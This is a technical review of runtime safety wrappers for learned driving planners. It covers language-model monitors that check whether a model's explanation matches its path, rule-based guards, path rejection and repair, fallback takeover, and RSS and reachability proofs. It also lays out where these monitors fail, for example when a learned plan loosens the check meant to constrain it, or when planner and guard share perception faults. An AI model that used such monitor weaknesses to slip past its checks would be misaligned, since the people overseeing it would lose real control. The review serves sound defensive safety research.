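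Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion weights that produces 6.4-second paths. They first judged the explanations alone and found a third of them unreliable. Most of the failures were factual errors about the scene, such as calling a vehicle in the next lane the "lead vehicle". They found 61 of 75 explanations for staying in lane reliable, but only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

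Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. In one example, the explanation described a lane change, but the path turned left into the kerb. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but even with a perfect mismatch detector, about three in four flagged paths would be safe.

Detecting mismatches automatically is also difficult, because a car that stays in its lane on a curved road can appear to be changing lanes. Yu and colleagues had four language models judge the match. Given only the raw coordinates of the path, the models had F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.62. When the monitor also described the path relative to the lane, the scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.82.

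These results assume that someone has already removed the unreliable explanations. People did this by hand in the study, but nobody does it in a moving car. If the model proposes to overtake on the left while a car is coming the other way, and the path matches that proposal, the monitor gives no warning. The monitor needs a separate check, such as a safe-distance rule, that does not rely on the model's description of the scene.

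## Correcting or replacing the learned plan

An alarm changes the car's path only if a component that controls the car acts on it. When a learned plan fails a wrapper's check, the wrapper can change the command to the nearest allowed one, reject or repair the planned path, or temporarily hand control to another planner. These methods all leave the learned network unchanged and differ mainly in how much driving capability the wrapper needs.

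### Moving a command to the nearest allowed one

The last place to intervene is just before the command reaches the throttle, brakes and steering. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) puts a set of explicit rules there. This guard is built around TFv6, an end-to-end planner trained by imitation that uses cameras, lidar and radar.

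The guard receives the proposed command $x_0$, which consists of two numbers. One runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the other is the steering. The guard also reads the network's planned path, its detected objects and its overhead map of the scene, plus the radar returns. It therefore doesn't treat the network as a strict black box. Each of its five rules turns this information into a limit on one of the two numbers:

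| Rule | Effect on the command |
|---|---|
| Collision on the planned path | Blocks the throttle, then brakes if the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed limit | Reduces the throttle and, if necessary, brakes gently |
| Red light | Brakes towards a full stop |
| Pedestrian | Yields early if someone is in the car's way or about to be |
| Steering | Allows less steering at higher speed |

The guard then carries out the allowed command closest to the proposed one:

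$$\min_x \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dx \le g.$$

The vector $g$ contains the limits, and the matrix $D$ assigns each limit to the pedals or the steering. This step is called a projection.

For a red light, the limit comes from the highest speed at which the car could still stop in the remaining distance $d$. If the car brakes at $a$ and currently drives at $v$, then

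$$v_{stop} = \sqrt{2ad}, \qquad g_{red} = \frac{v_{stop} - v}{v_c},$$

where $v_c$ converts a difference in speed into a pedal position. Suppose the car drives at 12 m/s with 16 m left, $a$ is 4 m/s² and $v_c$ is 2 m/s. Then $v_{stop}$ is 11.3 m/s and the limit is −0.34. The speed rule would allow 0.94 on a 50 km/h road, and there is no obstacle or pedestrian, so the red light sets the limit. For the steering, assume a largest sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a wheelbase of 3 m and a steering angle of one radian at full lock. The limit is then $4 \times 3/12^2 = 0.08$. If the network proposes (0.40, 0.12), the guard sends (−0.34, 0.08).

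Because every rule limits only one of the two numbers, the guard can move each number to its limit without an optimisation program. But unlike Yang and colleagues' friction rule, these rules cannot limit braking and steering jointly, so in a wet bend the guard can allow a combination that exceeds the tyres' grip.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction", but the example shows that this depends on $v_c$. The car has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop within 16 m, but if full braking is 8 m/s², a command of −0.34 gives only 2.7 m/s². The car brakes harder as its speed exceeds the target speed by more, and with these values it stops about 0.6 m beyond the intended point, which a small buffer can absorb. With a $v_c$ of 10 m/s, it would pass that point at almost 8 m/s. The paper does not give the value of $v_c$.

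The collision rule uses a distance based on RSS. For an obstacle moving in the same direction at speed $v_{obs}$, it is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a_{ego}} - \frac{v_{obs}^2}{2a_{obs}} + v\,\delta,$$

where $a_{ego}$ and $a_{obs}$ are the braking rates and $\delta$ is the delay before the brakes act. The formula omits the RSS term for acceleration during the response time. For two cars at 20 m/s, with the ego vehicle braking at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², it gives 45 m at a delay of one second, compared with 56.5 m in RSS. With a delay of 0.1 s, the difference is only about 1 m. The guard also blocks the throttle when an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away, so the omission matters mainly if the delay is long.

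An obstacle counts only if it is inside a corridor around the planned path. This prevents needless braking for cars parked at the kerb or oncoming traffic in a bend. If the planned path steers around the obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard allows the attempt, so a learned plan can loosen the rule meant to check it.

### Fewer collisions, slower driving

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same kind of hazard, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training, and the other changes how they look or where they are.

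The benchmark's Driving Score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that completes the whole route but receives one penalty of 0.7 scores 70. The Success Rate is the share of routes completed without a disqualifying infraction. Collisions and timeouts disqualify a route, but driving too slowly does not, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026), which tests a different wrapper on the same benchmark.

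On the unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the Success Rate from 70.7% to 81.3%, while the Driving Score hardly changed (79.5 to 80.0). Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. If these percentages refer to three runs of 100 routes, the counts fell from 19 to 9 for pedestrians and from 14 to 10 for vehicles. The drop for vehicles could easily be chance, but the drop across all three types, from 78 to 42, is much harder to explain that way. The figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences between the two tests may also have contributed.

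But the guard also slowed the car. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that the Driving Score treats a cautious stop much like a crash, and propose that benchmarks separate the two. This is reasonable, but the Success Rate has the opposite fault, because it ignores minimum-speed infractions.

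The guard slightly reduced performance on familiar routes, where the Driving Score fell from 90.2 to 86.7 and the Success Rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. On Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark whose situations TFv6 handles well, the Driving Score fell from 94.5 to 89 and the Success Rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The guard can only restrict commands, so intervening against a good plan usually reduces progress.

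In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar detected a solid object. In another, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. No allowed command could make that plan work, and a guard that corrects single commands cannot supply a better path, so the guard stopped the car and the route ended in a timeout. On a real road, stopping after the car has begun to cross the centre line could itself be dangerous.

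### Rejecting the whole path

A wrapper that receives a complete path can check where it leads before the car starts to follow it. The wrapper takes one or more candidate paths and a forecast of the surrounding traffic, and passes on a path that satisfies the check. If none does, the car needs a fallback.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) applies the same check to paths from two planners, the largely learned FlowDrive* and the rule-based PDM-Closed. The check assumes that other road users keep their current velocity and rejects any path on which the ego vehicle would be at fault for a collision within two seconds. If both paths pass, *Mosaic* chooses between them using a score for safety, progress and comfort. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², and this emergency stop is not checked.

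Both planners already contained a similar check, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². Le Large and colleagues switched it off and compared several combinations in 1,118 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive*, original check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
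| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed, new check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive*, new check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners, new check | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The stricter check and harder braking account for the reduction in collisions. Adding a second planner did not affect collisions, but fewer scenarios scored zero because the car more often had an acceptable way to continue. In scenes with crashed cars on the road, each planner scored zero on its own, while the two combined scored 29.8 out of 100.

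The two planners also failed together much more often than they would by chance. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. Both failed in 0.12% of steps, roughly 70 times the 0.0017% or so expected if the failures were independent. The same scenes are difficult for both planners, and the check uses the same forecast to evaluate both. A second planner therefore makes emergency stops rarer, but by far less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

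Le Large and colleagues attribute 12 of the 16 remaining collisions to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash. The other four came from the constant-velocity forecast and perception noise. The benchmark can therefore show little further improvement in safety, but the check has weaknesses that the benchmark does not test. For example, at 20 m/s, a plan to hold speed towards a stationary obstacle fails the check when the obstacle is 40 m away. The emergency stop needs 25 m on a dry road but 51 m on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, so on the wet road the car would hit the obstacle.

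### Repairing the part that breaks the rule

If most of a rejected path is good, a wrapper can keep that part, change the rest, and pass on the edited path. To do this, it needs a rule that identifies where the path goes wrong.

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It works with Apollo, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, planning and control, and treats the planning and control modules as black boxes. REDriver evaluates the planned path against Chinese traffic laws written in STL. If the robustness falls below a chosen threshold, it finds the first moment when this happens. It then calculates how strongly each quantity the car can control, such as its speed or its distance to the stop line, affects the robustness at that moment, and changes the one with the greatest effect.

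In the worked example, a car approaches a light that is about to turn red. The plan puts it at 24.8 m after four seconds, 35.9 m after six and 44.8 m after eight. REDriver moves the middle point back to 28.2 m and leaves the other two unchanged. The car would then have to average 1.7 m/s for two seconds and 8.3 m/s for the next two. Sun and colleagues don't account for how changing one point affects the others, because doing so would practically mean rebuilding the planner. The control module has to make the edited path drivable, and the result may break the rule again.

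The researchers tested REDriver by replaying simulated scenes in which Apollo usually broke the law. They counted a rule as enforced if the car complied in more than half of 100 repetitions, which is a lenient threshold for rules such as stopping at a red light. By this standard, REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules listed, including those on traffic lights, lane changes and one of the speed limits. The researchers attribute the failures to missing support in Apollo for functions such as overtaking and turn signals, since a wrapper that edits paths cannot add functions that the underlying system lacks.

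Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, avoid the undrivable jump by finding the last moment before the violation at which a compliant path still exists and replacing the plan from there on. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stop line 30 m ahead, and under its current plan it would cross the line in three seconds without stopping. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop, so it can follow the original plan for two more seconds before it has to brake.

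A rule can often be satisfied in several ways, so a logic solver first picks one, such as stopping before the line. A second program uses reachable sets to check whether the car can physically do this from the branching point. If it can't, the solver excludes that option and tries another. If every option fails, the car switches to a planner that breaks the rules as little as possible, or to a fail-safe path. Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a research vehicle.

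Branching late preserves as much of the learned plan as possible but uses up the safety margin. If the car in the example can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and ends up 2.5 m beyond the line. Assuming a lower braking rate would make the repair begin earlier.

### Taking over and giving back control

A fallback planner can drive until the learned planner's output is acceptable again. It plans its own path from the same scene and destination, so it must be more capable than a system that only brakes. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) describes a wrapper that adds such a fallback to end-to-end planners.

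Argus predicts three seconds of motion and checks for collisions, running a stop sign or red light, and standing still without a reason. It enlarges the predicted outlines of vehicles over time to allow for errors. When Argus takes over, a search program finds a path around fixed obstacles, and the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that Bernhard and Knoll use to model other drivers, sets the speed.

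Control can switch back and forth rapidly if a wrapper uses the same threshold to take over and to hand back. If the required gap is 36 m and the measured gap fluctuates between 35.8 and 36.2 m, the wrapper could switch several times a second, braking and accelerating each time. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. Argus takes over when at least four of the last five checks find a collision or a stop-signal hazard. While the fallback drives, Argus keeps checking the paths that the learned planner would have followed, and returns control only after 20 clean checks in a row, which takes one second at 20 checks a second.

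Wang and colleagues varied these numbers on ten routes with the planner UniAD. With the chosen settings, the car completed 60% of routes. Taking over at the first alarm reduced this to 30%. Requiring only ten clean checks reduced it to 40%, and requiring 40 checks reduced it to 50%. Ten routes are too few to find the best values, but reacting to every alarm clearly did badly.

The other wrappers handle switching differently. The guard around TFv6 keeps a confirmed obstacle in memory for a short time after it disappears from view. AutoAgent0 commits the car to a recovery manoeuvre and interrupts the manoeuvre only if a new hazard appears or the car isn't making progress. Mosaic chooses between its planners again at every time step. In four of 14 scenario types, it did up to 2.4 points worse than the better planner alone.

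Waiting for repeated alarms delays the response. In the tests with camera-based perception, the Argus monitor took 365 ms per frame. If a real car ran its checks one after another at that rate, four alarms would take about 1.5 s. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 29 m in that time.

Argus raised the Success Rate of three planners on Bench2Drive's 220 routes from 14–17% to 33–40%. UniAD's collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre, still far too many for a road. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement in Driving Score of 150%, but this combines 54% on Bench2Drive with 247% on a set of longer routes, where all scores rose from below 1 out of 100 to about 2. No planner completed any of the longer routes, with or without Argus.

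Wang and colleagues also connected Argus to Apollo and compared it with REDriver. On Bench2Drive, Apollo alone had a Success Rate of 12.7%, which rose to 30.5% with REDriver and 36.8% with Argus.

The fallback's settings would be risky on a real road. It aims to follow at 4 m plus the distance travelled in a quarter of a second, which is 9 m at 20 m/s. RSS requires 36 to 57 m at that speed with the parameters used earlier. The fallback's formula also includes a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what a good dry road allows. These values suit the simulator much better than a real car, although Wang and colleagues offer a formal argument that the fallback is safe.

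### Getting a stopped car moving again

A wrapper that can only brake will often leave the car stuck, as the timeouts with the TFv6 guard show. *AutoAgent0*, published in October 2026 by researchers at UCLA and three other US universities, adds a way to continue. It checks the learned planner's paths against a scene provided by a separate detector, so the check does not depend on the planner's perception. If every path is rejected, a vision-language model uses the front-camera image to pick one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into paths and checks them. After a rejection, the language model receives the reason and may try again. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

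The check gives each path a score:

$$G \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2L}{12}.$$

$G$ is zero if the program predicts that the car will collide within a short horizon, leave the road or have too little time before hitting a pedestrian. $T$ is 1 if there is enough time before any collision and 0 otherwise. $P$ measures progress from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the path ends close to the centre of a lane. The car may follow a path that scores at least 0.43. A path that leaves too little time before hitting another vehicle, but makes full progress and ends close to the centre of a lane, scores 7/12, or about 0.58, and passes. Good progress can therefore compensate for a short time to collision with a vehicle, but not with a pedestrian.

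Raising the threshold to 0.60 closes this gap. On a sample of 34 routes, it reduced collisions per route from 0.059 to 0.029 but increased timeouts from two to eight. At 0.84, there were no collisions and 12 timeouts.

Adding the parts one at a time to the planner SparseDriveV2 shows what each contributes on the 200 Fail2Drive routes:

| Configuration | Success Rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
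| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the check and better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The check alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the Success Rate, because the car stopped instead. The recovery manoeuvres helped the car finish more routes, but nearly tripled the number of collisions compared with braking. The configuration with the best Success Rate may not be the best choice for a passenger on a public road.

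In a separate comparison on 160 routes, an RSS wrapper reduced the Success Rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. The wrapper used the same parameter values as the running example, but its request to brake took effect only if braking scored higher than the learned plan, and the score rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, braking did not score higher, and the car hit them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about RSS as an envelope that the planner cannot override.

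Two further conditions favour AutoAgent0. Its developers trained extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles on about 4,350 images and sensor readings from the same simulator, and did not measure how much of the gain these detectors caused. The simulator also paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre. A typical choice took 4.2 s, during which a real car at 10 m/s would travel 42 m. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results do not demonstrate protection in real time. A car already stopped behind an obstacle can wait that long, so this design is better suited to getting unstuck than to emergencies.

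Across these tests, the benefit of a wrapper depends strongly on how good the planner already was:

| Planner and test | Source | Success Rate alone | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, Bench2Drive | Wang and colleagues | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| UniAD, unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes | *AutoAgent0* | 27.6% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2, unfamiliar routes | *AutoAgent0* | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| TFv6, unfamiliar routes | Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | 70.7% | 81.3% |
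| BridgeDrive, unfamiliar routes | *AutoAgent0* | 75.0% | 85.3% |
| TFv6, familiar routes | Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| BridgeDrive, familiar routes | *AutoAgent0* | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| TFv6, Bench2Drive | Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | 99.0% | 94.8% |

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a planner that already completes 95% of routes can gain at most five percentage points. But the losses in the table show that when a planner rarely fails, needless interventions outweigh the useful ones. A commercial planner should fail far less often than any of these. Adding a wrapper to it would be justified only if the wrapper prevented rare crashes, which tests with a few hundred short routes cannot measure.

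### What companies disclose about their checks

Like Mosaic, Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's layer for arbitrating between two driving stacks judge complete trajectories. Waymo's layer also relies on the planner's intermediate results. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo also has redundant hardware that can take over immediately. This protects against a computer failure, but a second computer running the same software would produce the same bad plan.

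Mobileye has published the RSS rule. Outsiders can use its formulas to calculate a safe distance, but the formulas don't show which parameter values a particular car uses or how it corrects a learned plan that breaks the rule.

In their descriptions, Waymo and NVIDIA do not give the check's thresholds, the conditions for returning control, or figures for how often the check rejects a plan, how many of those rejections were unnecessary, and how often the fallback fails as well. Such figures for Mosaic showed that two planners failed together 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and whether failures coincide is also a question for any other car with two stacks. A low rejection rate could mean that the plans are good or that the check misses most of the bad ones, so outsiders would also need to know about the incidents that occurred after a plan had passed.

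## What the guarantees say and what they assume

Most wrappers that come with a proof rely on the same induction over the drive. The car starts in a state from which it has a safe response, such as standing still. The wrapper accepts a new plan only if a safe response will still exist after the part of the plan that the car is about to drive. Otherwise, the car carries out the response stored with the last accepted plan. So if a safe response exists in one planning cycle, one also exists in the next, and so on for the whole drive.

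*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the building block of such proofs as a condition the car can check instantly, paired with a response that avoids a collision whenever the condition holds as the response begins. In car following, the condition is that the car is at least the safe distance behind the one ahead, and the response is braking.

### Two cars, step by step

The proof for car following compares two stopping points. If $x_r$ is the front bumper of the ego vehicle and $x_f$ the rear bumper of the car ahead, these points are

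$$s_r = x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_{min}}, \qquad s_f = x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}.$$

While the cars brake at rates $a_r$ and $a_f$, the points move at speeds of

$$\dot s_r = v_r\left(1 - \frac{a_r}{b_{min}}\right), \qquad \dot s_f = v_f\left(1 - \frac{a_f}{b_{max}}\right).$$

If the ego vehicle brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder, $s_r$ never moves forward. If the car ahead brakes no harder than $b_{max}$, $s_f$ never moves back. So if $s_r$ is behind $s_f$ when the ego vehicle starts to brake, it stays behind until both cars have stopped. (As in the RSS formula, $b_{min}$ has to be smaller than $b_{max}$.)

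In one example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, $b_{min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s², and the planner proposes one second of driving at a time. It first proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After that second, the ego vehicle would have travelled 21 m and reached 22 m/s, and braking at 6 m/s² would stop it 61.3 m from its starting point. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car ahead would stop at least 45 + 25 = 70 m from that same point. The wrapper therefore accepts the plan and stores the response "brake at 6 m/s² when this second is over".

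The car ahead happens to hold its speed, so its earliest stopping point moves to 90 m. The planner proposes another second of acceleration, after which the ego vehicle could stop only at 92 m. The wrapper rejects this plan, and the ego vehicle starts the stored braking, which would still end at 61.3 m. The ego vehicle brakes only until the planner proposes a plan that passes the check. A plan to hold 22 m/s, for example, would have passed, with a stopping point of 83.3 m.

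Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues run their induction over stretches of the drive instead of planning cycles. Two cars cannot collide without first coming too close, and from that moment the proper response leads either back to a safe gap or to a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the lengthwise proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. Translating the proved model into Python preserves the safety proof. Machine checking rules out algebra mistakes and forgotten cases, but it does not show that real traffic matches the model. The paper's monitors measure only how well the model matches a simulation.

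### Why the planner can be a black box

The argument does not depend on how a plan was produced. The car follows a plan only if it passes the check, and any plan that passes, even a bad one, leaves a safe response available.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested this with a malicious planner in a BMW 7-series. The planner chose random target speeds and steered the car from side to side with random frequency and amplitude. In one run, it accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car without reacting to the dummy. After seven seconds the wrapper took over, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy.

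Their wrapper generalises the braking response. Like the repair method of Lin and colleagues, it keeps each plan up to the last moment at which a safe manoeuvre exists, then appends a fail-safe trajectory. This trajectory can brake or swerve into a neighbouring lane, but it has to avoid everywhere that other road users could legally be, which is computed with SPOT's reachable sets. It covers five seconds and has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as at a safe distance behind the car ahead, because otherwise the proof would cover only those five seconds.

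All 127 test drives ended without a collision, though the moving car in the cut-in test was simulated. Pek and Althoff also ran the wrapper on recordings of a human driver in dense traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely, and 54 unnecessary. Of those 54, 33 came from missing right-of-way rules and 14 from the optimisation program failing to find a path.

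### Where the proof can fail

Althoff and Dolan (2014) explicitly limit the guarantee in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. The induction depends on five assumptions, each supporting a different step.

The first assumption is about perception. The wrapper checks the plan against the scene it perceives, and Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the gap in the example is really 35 m instead of 45 m, the car ahead can stop at 60 m, and the accepted plan no longer leaves a safe response. If the sensors miss a stationary car, a safe response may never have existed, in which case the induction fails at its starting point even though every calculation is correct.

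The guarantee that a safe response remains available from one cycle to the next depends on bounds on other people's behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that if the car ahead brakes harder than $b_{max}$, the inductive proof fails and there might be an accident. Braking beyond this bound does not always cause one. At 10 m/s², the car ahead would stop at 65 m, and the ego vehicle would still have 3.7 m to spare. But if the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops dead at 45 m, the stored response ends in a crash.

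If the model of the ego vehicle's dynamics is wrong, braking no longer keeps $s_r$ fixed. If the car in the example actually brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 81.5 m to stop and overshoots the 70 m by 11.5 m. Friction is one possible cause. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich et al., 2026) shows that faults or the car's own protection mechanisms can also take away its ability to brake. The safety model then still classifies the distance as safe, although the car can no longer brake as the model assumes. The paper's extension to RSS predicts how soon a protection mechanism will activate and adjusts the RSS parameters beforehand, so that the car can increase its distance while it can still brake. The paper extends the inductive proof to cover this, but the method cannot help when the brakes fail without warning.

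If the check of a new plan isn't finished in time, the wrapper can reject the plan and start the stored response, so the car loses progress but stays safe. The 14 solver failures had this effect. The proof fails only if the car continues past the checked part of the old plan while it waits. At 22 m/s, every tenth of a second of waiting moves the stopping point 2.2 m forward. Busy scenes take longer to check, so Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* first computes a quick, overcautious answer and refines it if time remains.

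Finally, the car must be able to carry out the fallback. Pek and Althoff plan braking and steering separately to save time, which they concede can produce undrivable paths when a manoeuvre depends heavily on both. If the car cannot follow the stored path, or the computer that should execute it has crashed, the "otherwise" branch of the induction provides no safe response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude faults such as crashes from RSS, which covers what they call nominal safety, meaning whether decisions are safe when hardware and software work as intended.

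### Four kinds of promise

Even when every assumption holds, methods that all go by the name "guarantee" promise different things:

| Guarantee | Promise if the assumptions hold | Left open on the present drive |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | The ego vehicle is not responsible for a crash | Whether it will be in one |
| Fail-safe planning with reachable sets | No collision while everyone else drives legally | What happens after an illegal manoeuvre |
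| Probabilistic certification | At each moment, the car is within its limits with at least a chosen probability | How often it will be outside them |
| Statistical coverage | A chosen share of cases stays within the margin on average | Whether this case is one of them |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not promise that an RSS car will avoid all crashes. A car in the middle lane, surrounded by other cars, cannot prevent one of them from hitting it, and the only way to eliminate that risk is not to drive.

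They also describe a crash for which nobody involved is responsible. The ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance. That car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle it had been hiding from view, and the ego vehicle, with no room to swerve, hits the stationary vehicle from behind. Under RSS, the ego vehicle isn't to blame, because it could assume that the car ahead would respond properly to whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved responded improperly, but it wasn't in the crash. The safety guarantee therefore allows this kind of crash, which few passengers would expect.

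Fail-safe planning offers legal safety, which is the aim of both *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* and SPOT. Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own proof similarly assumes that others obey traffic law. However, it allows others a wider range of behaviour, since it covers every legal manoeuvre and doesn't depend on the particular response that RSS assumes.

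Probabilistic certification is for systems with no usable worst case. If random disturbances follow a normal distribution, arbitrarily large ones are possible, and no controller can exclude a violation completely. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, accept a learned command if a backup plan would then still lead to a known safe set of states with high enough probability. Otherwise they change the command as little as possible. They require

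$$\Pr(x(k) \in \mathcal{X}) \ge p_x$$

at every time step $k$, where $x(k)$ is the state of the car and $\mathcal{X}$ the set of permitted states. With $p_x$ = 99% and ten steps a second, the car may be outside its limits for an average of six steps a minute. The formula doesn't limit the chance that a whole drive contains a violation.

The probability also covers uncertainty about the car itself. Wabersich and colleagues assume that their model's error stays within a known set with a probability of at least $p_\theta$, taken over the system's unknown parameters. Each car has only one set of parameters, so if $p_\theta$ is 99%, up to one car in a hundred may behave in ways the model doesn't cover. The 99% doesn't protect that car's passengers, because the same error is present at every step. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated car that learned to follow a path.

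Conformal margins, by contrast, average over encounters and calibration data, so they promise nothing about a drive that consists mostly of difficult merges.

### Proving once, refining on the road

If the bounds in a safety proof are fixed, either the proof rarely applies or the car hardly moves. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the bounds as symbols in the proof, and their values are filled in during operation.

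Their introductory example is a train that must stop before a point $e$. It is at position $x$ with speed $v$, can accelerate at $A$ and brake at $B$, and makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds. It may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

This is the RSS distance to a stationary obstacle, with $T$ as the response time. In the adaptive version, a command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, and nobody knows $\theta$ and $\varphi$ in advance. The shield has only a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$, so it can count on braking at

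$$\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi.$$

An expert proves once that the rule is safe for any correct bounds that make the braking rate $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$ positive. Suppose $B$ is 1 m/s² and the train starts with $\underline\theta$ = 0.8 and $\bar\varphi$ = 0.2 m/s². At 20 m/s, it must allow 333 m for braking. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05 m/s², 222 m is enough, and the same proof still applies. Feng and colleagues also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

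Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts this chance from a safety budget $\varepsilon$, and when the budget is used up, the bounds stay as they are. By the main theorem, the system remains safe throughout with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk at each time step. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without using their values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favourable result.

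Four simulated case studies compare this shield with one whose bounds never change and with no shield at all. Two involve trains, one a robot that has to find a bridge across a river at night, and one an aircraft avoiding another. None involves a car. Returns, the learner's total reward, are comparable only within a row:

| Case | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed shield | Crashes without a shield, in training | Crashes without a shield, in testing |
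|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

The numbers are averages over three training runs. Neither shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive one recovered much of the performance that the fixed one lost. In the river case, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, it never learned to cross. The adaptive shield added at most 15% to the training time. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 required little or no human help, and an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

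The simulated worlds follow the model used in the proof, so the absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it looks. The results show that the software works and that adapting helps, but they cannot confirm the budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode used in all but the first case. A fleet making a million trips a day, each with that budget, could still average one unsafe trip every ten days.

Road friction would be a hard case for this method. For quantities that vary along the route, such as the slope of a track, the shield needs a limit on how quickly they can change, and it loosens each bound as the train moves away from where it was measured. Slope changes gradually, but a car can go from dry asphalt to ice within a metre, so braking measured on the last stretch gives almost no information about friction on the next. The statistics also assume independent noise. If a camera model keeps mistaking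 snow for a dry road, averaging many images would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Faults shared by planner and guard

If the guard and the planner get their object list from the same learned perception, a pedestrian it fails to detect is missing from both the plan and the check. The induction then proves safety only for a scene without the pedestrian. Hoffmann and colleagues note that neither RSS nor reachability checks account for such errors, and that developers usually counter them with redundant sensing or information from other vehicles.

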